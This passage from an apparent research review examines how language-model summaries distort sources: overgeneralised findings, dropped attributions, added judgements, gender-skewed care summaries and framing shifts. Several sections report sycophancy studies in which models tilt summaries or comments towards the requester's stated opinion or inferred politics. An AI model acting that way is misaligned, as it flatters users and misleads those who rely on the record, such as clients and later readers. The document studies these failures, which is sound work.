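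They conclude that newer models tend to do worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception, and they recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The recommendation is shaky. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40% is twice the abstracts' rate and almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which they count as significantly different. Neither model meets the stricter threshold they set for this analysis. The Claude models also got worse with each version in the table, from 19% to 31% to 40%.

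The definition of a generalised text is also strict. One abstract stated that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and GPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The coders counted this as broader because of the tense, though many careful editors would accept it. Peters and Chin-Yee reply that a user who asks only for a summary should get the original scope, whether or not the broader claim is justified. That is fair as a test of faithfulness, but the score counts a change of tense the same as the loss of a patient group, although the two are not equally serious. Changes from quantified claims to generic ones were the most common type, so the result doesn't depend on tense alone.

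Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts, using expert summaries of 100 medical articles from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts generalised about as often as the articles themselves. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds exaggerate differences when the rates are high. For example, LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts had 39 times the odds of the originals, but their rate of generalised conclusions was only about four and a half times as high, at 89% compared with 20%. The human summaries were also a demanding standard, since experts wrote them for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that press officers, who have reasons to promote a finding, might generalise more.

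The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an effect like trying not to think of a pink elephant, but they acknowledge that this is untested. Summary length could also explain the result. A single broad sentence made a whole summary count as generalised, so if the instruction led to longer summaries, they were more likely to contain one, and the analysis did not adjust for length. The instruction used by Du and colleagues worked better, perhaps because "Keep uncertain statements uncertain" specifies what to preserve. A model asked only to avoid inaccuracies could still write "Text reminders reduce missed appointments", since that sentence can pass as accurate.

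All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current models. Du and colleagues tested three somewhat newer models that still removed hedges, but those models summarised patient records, which seldom contain results that could be applied to a wider population.

### Beliefs that a model checks instead of reporting

To keep attributions intact, a model must separate what someone believes from whether it is true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, first released in 2024. In the task that drew the most attention, a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, even when X is false.

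GPT-4o correctly acknowledged a user's stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Among the 24 models tested, those released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The models tended to correct the user instead of confirming that the user held the belief. *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, published by the science news site Scimex, wrongly reported that the models had failed to correct false beliefs.

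The result is less alarming for summaries, which mostly report what other people believe. When the question was about a third person ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older ones. The task also presents the belief and the question together, with nothing to shorten, so it doesn't test whether a model would keep "Mary believes that" in a summary. And X is always a claim that is clearly true or false, unlike "Dana has stopped trying".

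KaBLE points to a different danger for records. A model that corrects a false belief may fail to record that anyone held it. If a patient believes that her neighbours are poisoning her, her psychiatrist needs that belief in the notes because it is false.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, looked for the cause using ten models that anyone can download, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones, and with "vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. That would make sense if the models were judging whether the claim was true instead of reading the user's statement, since someone who doubts a false claim is right.

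The models' written reasoning supports this. On false claims, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time when they had checked the claim in their reasoning and 75.8% when they hadn't. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could mostly do the task but tended to judge whether the claim was true instead. Nguyen and Salim warn that a note-taking assistant that does this may correct statements the user only wanted it to write down, though they tested neither note-taking nor the leading commercial models.

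## Evaluations and characterisations the source did not contain

A model can keep every attribution and hedge and still add a judgement that nobody in the source made. It may do this through a single word, the choice and order of facts, or a closing sentence about what the facts mean.

### How a judgement gets in

Suppose Dana's caseworker offers her a place in a sleep group and she replies, "No thanks, not at the moment." The notes also show that she came to ten appointments this year and then missed two.

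| How the judgement enters | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of word | Dana said "No thanks, not at the moment" to the sleep group | Dana refused the sleep group |
| Selection | Dana came to ten appointments, then missed two | Dana missed two appointments |
| Closing sentence | Dana missed two appointments and sleeps about four hours a night | Dana missed two appointments and sleeps about four hours a night. This highlights a worrying pattern of disengagement |

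"Declined" and "refused" both mean that Dana turned the offer down, but "refused" suggests that she was being difficult or should have accepted.

Selection is harder to catch. "Dana missed two appointments" is true and the source supports it, so someone checking the summary sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong. Order can have a similar effect. "Dana came to ten appointments but missed two" leaves a worse impression of her than "Dana missed two appointments but came to ten", though both contain the same facts.

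The closing sentence is the easiest to spot. "Worrying" and "disengagement" are judgements, and "pattern" implies that the two absences are connected. The sentence also looks like the summary's main point, so a busy reader may remember only that.

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026), a benchmark on changing the slant of a news text while preserving its facts, uses a similar division, covering evaluative words, prominence and agency (who appears to be responsible for an event). "Dana lost touch with the service" and "The service lost touch with Dana" can describe the same lack of contact, but the first suggests that Dana was responsible and the second that the service was.

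### The same notes with the gender changed

A slant in summaries of real people's records is hard to trace to the model. If summaries of men's care notes sound bleaker than summaries of women's, the men may have been more ill. Rickman (2025) ruled out that explanation by giving models the same notes twice and changing only the person's gender. The London School of Economics study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, appeared in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*.

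The notes came from a London local authority, where social workers wrote short descriptions of older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 first corrected the spelling and punctuation, then produced a second version of each note with the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", for example. Rickman left out notes that would not describe a comparable situation after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Both notes in a pair also had to have the same number of sentences and the same number of words per sentence, apart from words like "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs.

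Four models summarised them: BART and T5, both released in 2019, and small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024. Each model worked with six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

Both versions of a note contain the same illnesses, falls and social worker's opinions. If a model writes "complex" more often about men, the difference must come from how the model responds to the person's gender, because the word appears equally often in both versions of the notes. One pair would prove little, since these models can produce a different summary each time they run. Rickman therefore compared word counts across thousands of summaries and corrected for the large number of words tested.

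Gemma showed the largest differences. Each column below covers 3,702 of its summaries:

| Word | Times used in women's summaries | Times used in men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The words "text" and "describe" appear more in summaries about women because Gemma often opened these with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas for men it tended to go straight to the needs. Gemma wrote that one man of 84 had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but referred to "health complications"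 for the woman.

For men, Gemma also used about 5% more words about physical health, 8% more about mental health and 10% more about physical appearance. It used subjective words, such as "dirty" and "rude", almost equally often for both genders.

Two programs that score the tone of a text both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men, but only by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so the programs were hardly measuring the same thing. Rickman had already dropped a third program because it gave different scores to the original notes when only the gender changed. The word counts are better evidence than the tone scores, and they show what a care worker would read.

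Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, mostly in which facts they included. BART ended one woman's summary by stating that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. This difference could be chance, but Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect what a care professional does. BART also used about 6% more subjective words for men.

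Llama 3's result shows equal treatment, but not neutrality. The study compares two summaries with each other, so a model that called every client evasive would pass. Llama 3 also prepared the notes that it later summarised. The matching checks make it unlikely that this explains the result, but it would have been better to prepare the notes with a different tool.

The comparison also doesn't show which summary in a pair is faithful to the notes. Gemma left a judgement out of the woman's summary if the social worker wrote "complex medical history", but added one to the man's if the social worker only listed the conditions. Rickman favours omission as the explanation, because a search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases in which any of the four models had named a condition that was missing from the notes. This is good evidence that the models rarely invented diagnoses, but "complex" and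 "despite her limitations" aren't diagnoses, so the search doesn't show whether they came from the notes.

Rickman argues that such summaries could lead to unequal care, because care workers judge need partly from what they read. That is plausible, but no care workers took part in the study. According to LSE, over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, and it is unclear which models they use.

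The direction of the slant may also depend on the type of document. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies found gender bias. In one study, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that described men as more assertive and independent than women. Gemma's care summaries instead made women sound more independent. Being described as independent would make a job applicant look good, but it could make someone who needs help with washing less likely to get it.

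### How often the tone changes

Rickman's method finds a slant only when a model treats two groups differently. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) instead compared each text with its own summary. The texts were 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the two labels counted as a change of framing.

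| Model | Reviews with changed framing | Interviews with changed framing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average of these eight figures is 21.86%, which Alessa and colleagues describe as roughly one summary in five. Most of the changes were towards neutral, so this average is not the rate at which models add opinions. For every model, with both reviews and interviews, more summaries moved towards neutral than away from it. Phi-3's high figure for reviews comes mainly from positive reviews that it made neutral, which happened in 21.2% of cases.

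The changes most relevant to added judgement are those from a neutral text to a positive or negative summary. About 10% to 12% of the interview summaries changed this way, mostly to negative, compared with 2% to 3% of the review summaries. Making an enthusiastic review sound neutral also misrepresents it, but doesn't add a judgement that the reviewer never made.

Some of the apparent changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a text and on the summary were unrelated, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even when the tone hadn't changed, which is nearly as high as Llama 3's rate for reviews. A text and its summary resemble each other, so the mistakes probably often coincide and the real effect is likely smaller. Even so, the lowest rates in the table don't reliably show how often the tone changed.

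The example that Alessa and colleagues print raises the same doubt. A buyer praises a Samsung tablet as fun and useful, complains about its storage, and ends by returning it and calling it a disappointment. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary adds no criticism but leaves out some praise, such as "very light and attractive". Many people would also call the original review negative.

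They also measured whether summaries favoured the beginning of a text. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer in meaning to the first third of the source than to the middle third. The summary of a review that starts with praise and gets to the faults later could therefore be too favourable, even if the model added no praise.

More recent work also suggests that selection causes much of the change in tone. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI browsers' summaries of news articles tended to reduce negative feeling. It also examined 159 neutral articles for which all three summaries were more negative than the original, and 70 articles without fear for which all three conveyed more of it. The main cause in these cases was a skewed presentation of facts from the source. The summaries condensed the criticism and mostly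 dropped the context that had softened it.

Individual texts can also change a lot when the average barely moves. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 rewrote people's arguments to improve them, and the average tone score fell slightly, from 13.18% to 11.39%. But only about a quarter of the texts stayed within 20% of their original score, so most writers got back something noticeably more positive or more negative than they had written. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the model tends towards neutrality.

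### Conclusions the model appends

*FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) includes an example of an added verdict. The paper, by researchers at the online marketplace MercadoLibre, presents a method for checking summaries of customer reviews by reducing each text to short claims, such as "shoes, comfortable", and comparing them. In the example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to summarise, in the customers' own words, eight mostly favourable reviews of a necklace. The model ended with "Recommended for a unique pendant design", which the researchers describe as its own conclusion from the overall tone of the reviews.

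Two of the eight customers recommended the necklace, one of them "strongly". The example therefore shows a lost attribution, in which two people's advice became a general recommendation that seems to represent all eight. If no customer had recommended the necklace, it would be a clear case of an added judgement, because a person can like a present without advising anyone else to buy it.

The same summary contains a better example, which Anghinoni and Sanchez don't discuss. One customer wrote, "Not a great quality item, but right for the price." GPT-3.5 turned this into "Good quality item for the price". The new wording is close to the original and fits the other reviews, but it reverses the customer's opinion of the quality.

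Volunteer editors have listed many appended conclusions in Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page for finding undisclosed machine-written text. One habit they describe is inflating a subject's importance. An article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia gave its founding year, 1989, and added that this marked "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another article traced the spelling of a Philippine town's name, then claimed that the etymology showed "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance".

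Editors also describe "superficial analyses", which models often attach to the end of a sentence with a word such as "highlighting", "reflecting" or "underscoring". For example, an article on a pancake restaurant in Adelaide mentioned news coverage of incidents nearby, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The sentence cited a source that did not exist. Under Wikipedia's rules, such remarks usually count as unattributed opinion or as a conclusion found in no source. The editors warn that newer chatbots with web search may credit these remarks to a named critic, whether or not the critic wrote anything similar.

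The catalogue is useful because its editors see a lot of this text, but it can't show how common the habits are because it doesn't count them in a representative set of summaries. Editors also notice articles partly because of these habits, so the examples are bound to contain them. According to the page, people write this way too, and many of the examples are whole articles, not summaries of a particular source. The habits also change. In October 2026, the editors' short list of the most common signs in new text included vague claims of connection and an emphasis on media coverage, but not inflated significance.

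### Why models add judgements

One sentence about Dana's year can't hold her attendance, her sleep, the sleep group and her sister's opinion, so any writer has to leave something out. The lack of space doesn't explain why the choices lean in one direction, or why models add words and conclusions that take up more of it.

Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" argues that the cause is the text models learn from. Writing on the internet usually describes famous people in positive, important-sounding terms, so a model replaces unusual details with common praise. For example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". This explanation fits what the page's editors have seen, but they have not tested it. Rickman's results suggest that it can't be the full explanation, at least for gender. Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year and both learned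 from huge amounts of web text, yet only Gemma's summaries differed by gender. The two models differ in too many other ways for the study to identify the reason.

Preference training is another possible cause. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people like answers that sound confident and end with a clear message, the model will learn to add one. Researchers suspect that this training also encourages sycophancy. It can't explain every difference that Rickman found, because BART and T5 did not go through preference training and still included different facts for men and women. Gemma did go through it, and its summaries differed more in wording. Testing this explanation would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, which neither Rickman nor Alessa and colleagues did.

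The user's request may also matter, since asking for "key insights" more or less invites the model to judge what is important. Alessa and colleagues tested the opposite request, telling three models to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment. For interviews, changes of framing fell by only about one percentage point in each model. For reviews, they fell from 34.5% to 25.5% with Phi-3 but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% with Llama 3.2. Making negative words less likely as the model wrote also gave mixed results. With Llama 3 8B, it reduced changes of framing slightly for reviews, from 14.5% to 13.6%, but increased them for interviews, from 21.9% to 24.9%.

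These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment also doesn't show whether asking for insight makes things worse, because no model was asked for it. A simple test would be to have one model summarise the same documents with and without the word "insights" in the prompt, then ask people who don't know which prompt produced each summary to mark every judgement that the source lacks.

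## Summaries that lean towards the reader's view

The judgements in a summary can also depend on who asks for it. Suppose Dana's caseworker pastes in the transcript of their conversation and writes, "Dana has lost motivation. Please summarise this." A sycophantic model can confuse fact and opinion in two ways.

The summary may state the caseworker's opinion as a fact: "Dana has lost motivation and missed her last two appointments." Nobody in the conversation said that Dana had lost motivation. That claim came from the caseworker's request, which the model processed together with the transcript, and a reader of the summary can't tell which source each claim came from. The caseworker is unlikely to object, because she already believes it.

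Alternatively, the model may leave out her opinion but choose facts that support it. For example, it could open with the missed appointments and leave out the four hours of sleep. A sentence-by-sentence check would not catch this. A reader's wishes can have the same effect as their beliefs. If the caseworker asks for a summary of the year's notes "to show that Dana is ready to leave the service", the model may include the ten appointments Dana kept and leave out the two she missed.

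### Keeping the source fixed

A summary can be slanted without being sycophantic. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* reports that summaries took a more neutral stance than the original for 41.2% of pro-Republican articles but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The researchers did not vary who was reading, so any slant behind this gap would be the same for every reader. The gap may not reflect a slant at all, because their closer reading suggested that the articles express the two stances differently. Rickman's gender-swapped care notes also showed a slant that depended on the client rather than the reader.

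A researcher can test for sycophancy by keeping the source fixed and changing only the view that the user states in the request. A request that states no view serves as the baseline. Raters who don't know which request produced which summary then rate the stance of each one. The differences between the ratings show how far the summaries follow the reader's view.

The numbers below are invented. Raters score summaries of Dana's conversation from −5 (the missed appointments are her fault) to +5 (her circumstances explain them), and they give the conversation itself a 0.

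| Model | No view stated | "Dana has stopped trying" | "Dana is worn out" | Difference between the two views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −3 | +2 | 5 |
| C | −2 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

Model A's summaries blame Dana by the same amount whatever the caseworker thinks, so the model has a constant lean but is not sycophantic. Model B's summaries are balanced until the caseworker states a view, and then they shift towards it. Model C's summaries lean against Dana from the start and also shift towards the caseworker's view. A researcher who tested only the harsh view, with no baseline, would think C more sycophantic than B, because C scores −4 and B scores −3. However, the caseworker's remark moved C by two points and B by three. In a real test, each figure would need to be an average over many conversations.

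*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three conditions for debates. On 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, a simulated user is neutral, agrees with a claim or disagrees with it. An assistant has its own position if it reaches the same verdict with all three users, and is sycophantic if its verdict follows the user. Across 13 assistants, the median rate of sycophancy was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued their side. The researchers describe the second rate as two to three times the first, but the second median is only about 1.6 times the first.

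A stated opinion can also be information that could reasonably change someone's mind. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a condition in which an unnamed third person holds the opinion, and measures how much further the model shifts when the user holds it. If Model B scored −2 after "A colleague thinks Dana has stopped trying", only one point of its three-point shift would be due to the user. This distinction matters for the predictions and moral judgements tested in the paper, but less for a summary. The conversation is the same whatever anyone thinks of it, so neither shift belongs in a record of what Dana said.

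A single rating of a summary's stance doesn't show whether the model stated the caseworker's opinion as fact or only chose facts that suit that opinion. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on statistical reports, separates changes in factual claims from changes in tone alone, and raters of summaries could do the same.

The test also needs the source to stay the same, but a search tool selects what it summarises. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which retrieval systems favoured material that matched the query's perspective. When an officer's own account is the only input to a police report, the test has no separate source to hold fixed.

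Some doctors want tests of this kind. According to the digital health news site Pulse+IT, Goodman and colleagues warned of "sycophantic summaries" of patient records and compared the model to an eager assistant who tells the boss what he expects to hear. EHRIntelligence reports that Goodman wants clinical summary standards to include stress tests for sycophancy. Their opinion article did not measure how often such summaries occur.

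### Court decisions summarised for each side

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, came close to running the fixed-source test. They had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. Each model summarised every decision with four different prompts, which made 1,600 summaries. One prompt only asked for a summary. The other three told the model it was a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer for criminal cases, and a judge or the lawyer for one of the two sides for private cases.

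The requests differed in their instructions as well as the job title. The judge had to be impartial, and the prosecutor had to consider facts both for and against the accused, as Swiss law requires. The lawyers had to give the arguments that would help their client, then the supporting facts, then answers to likely objections.

Two other models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, rated the summaries. Rating started with a list of the legally relevant facts in the decision, without legal conclusions or value judgements. The models labelled each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for the defence, or for the plaintiff in private cases, and checked whether the summary included it. The favourability score is the percentage of favourable facts that the summary included minus the percentage of unfavourable facts it included. A summary with 50% of the favourable facts and 45% of the unfavourable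 ones would score 5 points. Cho and colleagues repeated the procedure for the court's legal reasoning.

Summaries for the lawyers included fewer of the facts than summaries for a judge or for nobody in particular. Lack of space probably wasn't the reason, because o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 when it had no role. The extra words probably went into the requested arguments and rebuttals.

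The favourability scores are less clear. This table shows them for criminal cases, in percentage points, where a higher score favours the defence. Swissblawg is a law blog whose expert summaries served as a comparison.

| Summary written for | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
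| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Swissblawg readers | 1.2 | 4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

The scores for facts give little support to Cho and colleagues' claim that the patterns in criminal law are strong and consistent. The defence summaries scored only 1.1 or 2.2 points higher than the prosecution summaries, less than the standard deviation of any of these scores. They scored the same as the blog and lower than the summaries with no role, so asking for the defence's side did not make the choice of facts more favourable to the defence than a plain request did. The reasoning scores fit the claim better, with a gap of about 7 points between defence and prosecution. In private law, the gaps between the two sides' lawyers were also small for facts, at 1.6 and 2.5 points. For reasoning, they were much smaller than in criminal law, and the two raters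 disagreed about which lawyer's summaries were more favourable to the plaintiff.

People saw a much stronger lean than the scores showed. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases and judged whether each one favoured the defence or the plaintiff. In the five criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with under 20% of its prosecution summaries. The gap probably arises because the scores only count which points a summary includes. Annotators also notice the order, the wording and the space given to each argument, so a summary can mention facts from both sides and still argue for one. However, the sample is small, and the annotators' agreement was moderate for criminal cases (0.47, where 0 is chance) and only fair for private ones (0.28).

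In an earlier check in the same study, OpenAI's o3-mini rated bias from 0 to 10 by looking for points in the blog's summary that the model's summary lacked. Summaries for a judge scored about 6.5, and those for the lawyers about half a point more. The instructions gave o3-mini the expected result in advance by describing the blog's summary as neutral and the model's as "tailored to support" a particular role.

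The study by Cho and colleagues can't show whether instructions to be balanced help, because only the judge and prosecutor requests included them and neither role was tested without them. They report that summaries favoured the assigned role even with these instructions. The prosecution summaries were close to even on facts, possibly because of the instruction, but they were the least favourable to the defence on reasoning.

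A model that writes for the defence when told to is not being sycophantic in the usual sense, and Cho and colleagues prefer the term "motivated reasoning". They worry more that a model could work out a user's role from earlier conversations and tailor summaries without being asked. They did not test this, because every request named the user's role.

### Evidence from other tasks

Direct evidence on summarising is limited. Of these studies, only the legal one had models summarise the same text for different readers, and it varied the reader's job rather than a stated opinion. The studies of feedback, political commentary and question answering offer only indirect evidence of whether a caseworker's remark would change a summary.

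Research on feedback came first. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked chatbots to comment on texts such as arguments and poems. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The researchers attributed part of this behaviour to preference training, because people tend to favour answers that match their own views. The chatbots they tested are now obsolete, and feedback, unlike a summary, is meant to evaluate the text.

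The closest recent work is by Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They used 450 short, invented news texts, each with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing position. In one, stricter air quality rules bring more investment in renewable energy but higher costs for manufacturers. Thirteen models commented on each text in up to 200 words. The request gave no information about the user, a description of the user's political type, an opinion from the user, or both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the thirteen, judged the comments:

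| What the request revealed | Comments that omitted one side's facts or arguments | Comments that treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 9% | 18% |
| Political type | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

The omissions matter most for summaries, since a summary can also lean through what it leaves out. However, the models had to give an opinion on the news, which invites them to take a side, while a request for a summary does not. The judges' scores for political stance also correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 comments.

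Models that moved towards a user's stated opinion were often not the ones that moved towards what people of the user's political type tend to think. Llama 3.3 70B was among the most responsive to stated opinions and the least responsive to political types. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the views typical of the user's type but away from the user's stated opinions. A test that varied only the caseworker's stated opinion could therefore pass a model that tailors its summaries to her profession.

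*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary conversations, because real users rarely begin with a label or a speech. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. Models then explained political topics with and without a student's chat history, and the student rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The paper calls excessive mirroring of a user's views "perspective sycophancy". The term refers to how a model frames information, so it covers a model that describes a news article from a liberal user's standpoint without ever agreeing with the user.

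Mirroring increased only when the model could correctly infer the student's politics. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In those cases, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when the model couldn't infer the student's views. The effect was modest, the group was small, and the task was explanation rather than summarization, but the result suggests that a long history could tilt a summary even if the request is neutral.

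Studies of question answering use the newest models and the largest tests, but the task is the least like summarising. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and two other recent models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. Telling them that the user would never see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models mostly give claims in the prompt too much weight, whoever makes them. If that also holds for summaries, the caseworker's remark could get into the record without any attempt to please her.

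The wording of the remark probably matters too. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions and found that a confidently stated opinion was among the strongest influences on sycophancy, while the user's claimed expertise mattered little. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy when a user asked a question, but 24 percentage points more when the user expressed the same claim in another form. "Did Dana seem motivated?" may therefore be safer than "Dana has lost motivation", though neither study tested this on summaries.

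Results may not carry over from one task to another. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term covers behaviour as different as agreeing with a false claim and praising the user too much. A model that doesn't go along with a user's wrong quiz answers could still leave out the half of a transcript that conflicts with the reader's view.

### When tailoring is legitimate

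A defence lawyer who asks for a summary of the case for her client isn't misled when she gets one, because she knows what she requested and the prosecutor will put the other side. Cho and colleagues rightly object to the usual assumption that each text has one best summary, because readers need different things from the same text. But the lawyer still needs accurate sentences. If the summary drops "the defence argued that", she may rely on a point that the court rejected. She also needs to see the strongest evidence against her client, or she will be unprepared for it.

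The same text misleads when someone files it as a neutral record. The record usually doesn't include the original request, so the next reader sees a list of facts and can't tell that they were chosen to support one side. A heading such as "Arguments for the defence" would prevent much of the harm.

In social care, it helps to distinguish asking for a summary of a topic from asking for support for a conclusion. "Summarise what Dana said about her housing" narrows the summary, but a colleague who disagrees with the caseworker could still use it. "Summarise the evidence that Dana has lost motivation" leaves out any evidence that she hasn't. The caseworker could ask for all the evidence about Dana's motivation, for and against, and still get what she needs.

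Sometimes the caseworker's remark is new information. If Dana told her by phone that she had given up on the service, the record should probably include it, as "The caseworker reports that Dana said by phone that she had given up on the service." A model that ignored everything its user said would leave this out. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions to resist the user's suggestions also made models less likely to accept answers from reliable sources, including correct ones. Asking the model to attribute the caseworker's remarks to her may avoid that trade-off, because the record can then include them without presenting them as something Dana said in the conversation.

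## AI answers about the news

A chatbot's answer about the news usually includes both reported events and what politicians, experts and campaigners say about them. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check whether such answers distinguish between the two.

### How the journalists rated the answers

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) evaluates answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to all four assistants. The questions came from real audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and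 10 June 2025, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 of them. Some broadcasters added local questions, which supplied some of the published examples but don't count towards the main percentages.

The 271 journalists did not see which assistant had written an answer. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context (whether a non-expert would learn enough to understand the answer), the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialisation. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy, for example, was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

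To pass the test for separating opinion from fact, an answer had to make clear which statements were opinions and credit them to the right people. Editorialisation meant adding words that implied a point of view or value judgement absent from the cited source. Journalists assessed editorialisation only in the 2,221 answers that used or referred to their own broadcaster's content, because the EBU wanted to know how often readers might blame the broadcaster for the assistant's opinion.

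| Criterion | Answers with significant issues | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8–40% |
| Context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 6% | 1–17% |
| Editorialisation | 6% (141 of 2,221) | 2–15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26–67% |

By this count, AI assistants confuse opinion with fact much less often than they get facts or sources wrong. The rate ranged from 6% to 8% across the four assistants. Rates of editorialisation varied more, with Gemini reaching 11%. The two 6% figures can't be added together, because one answer can have both faults.

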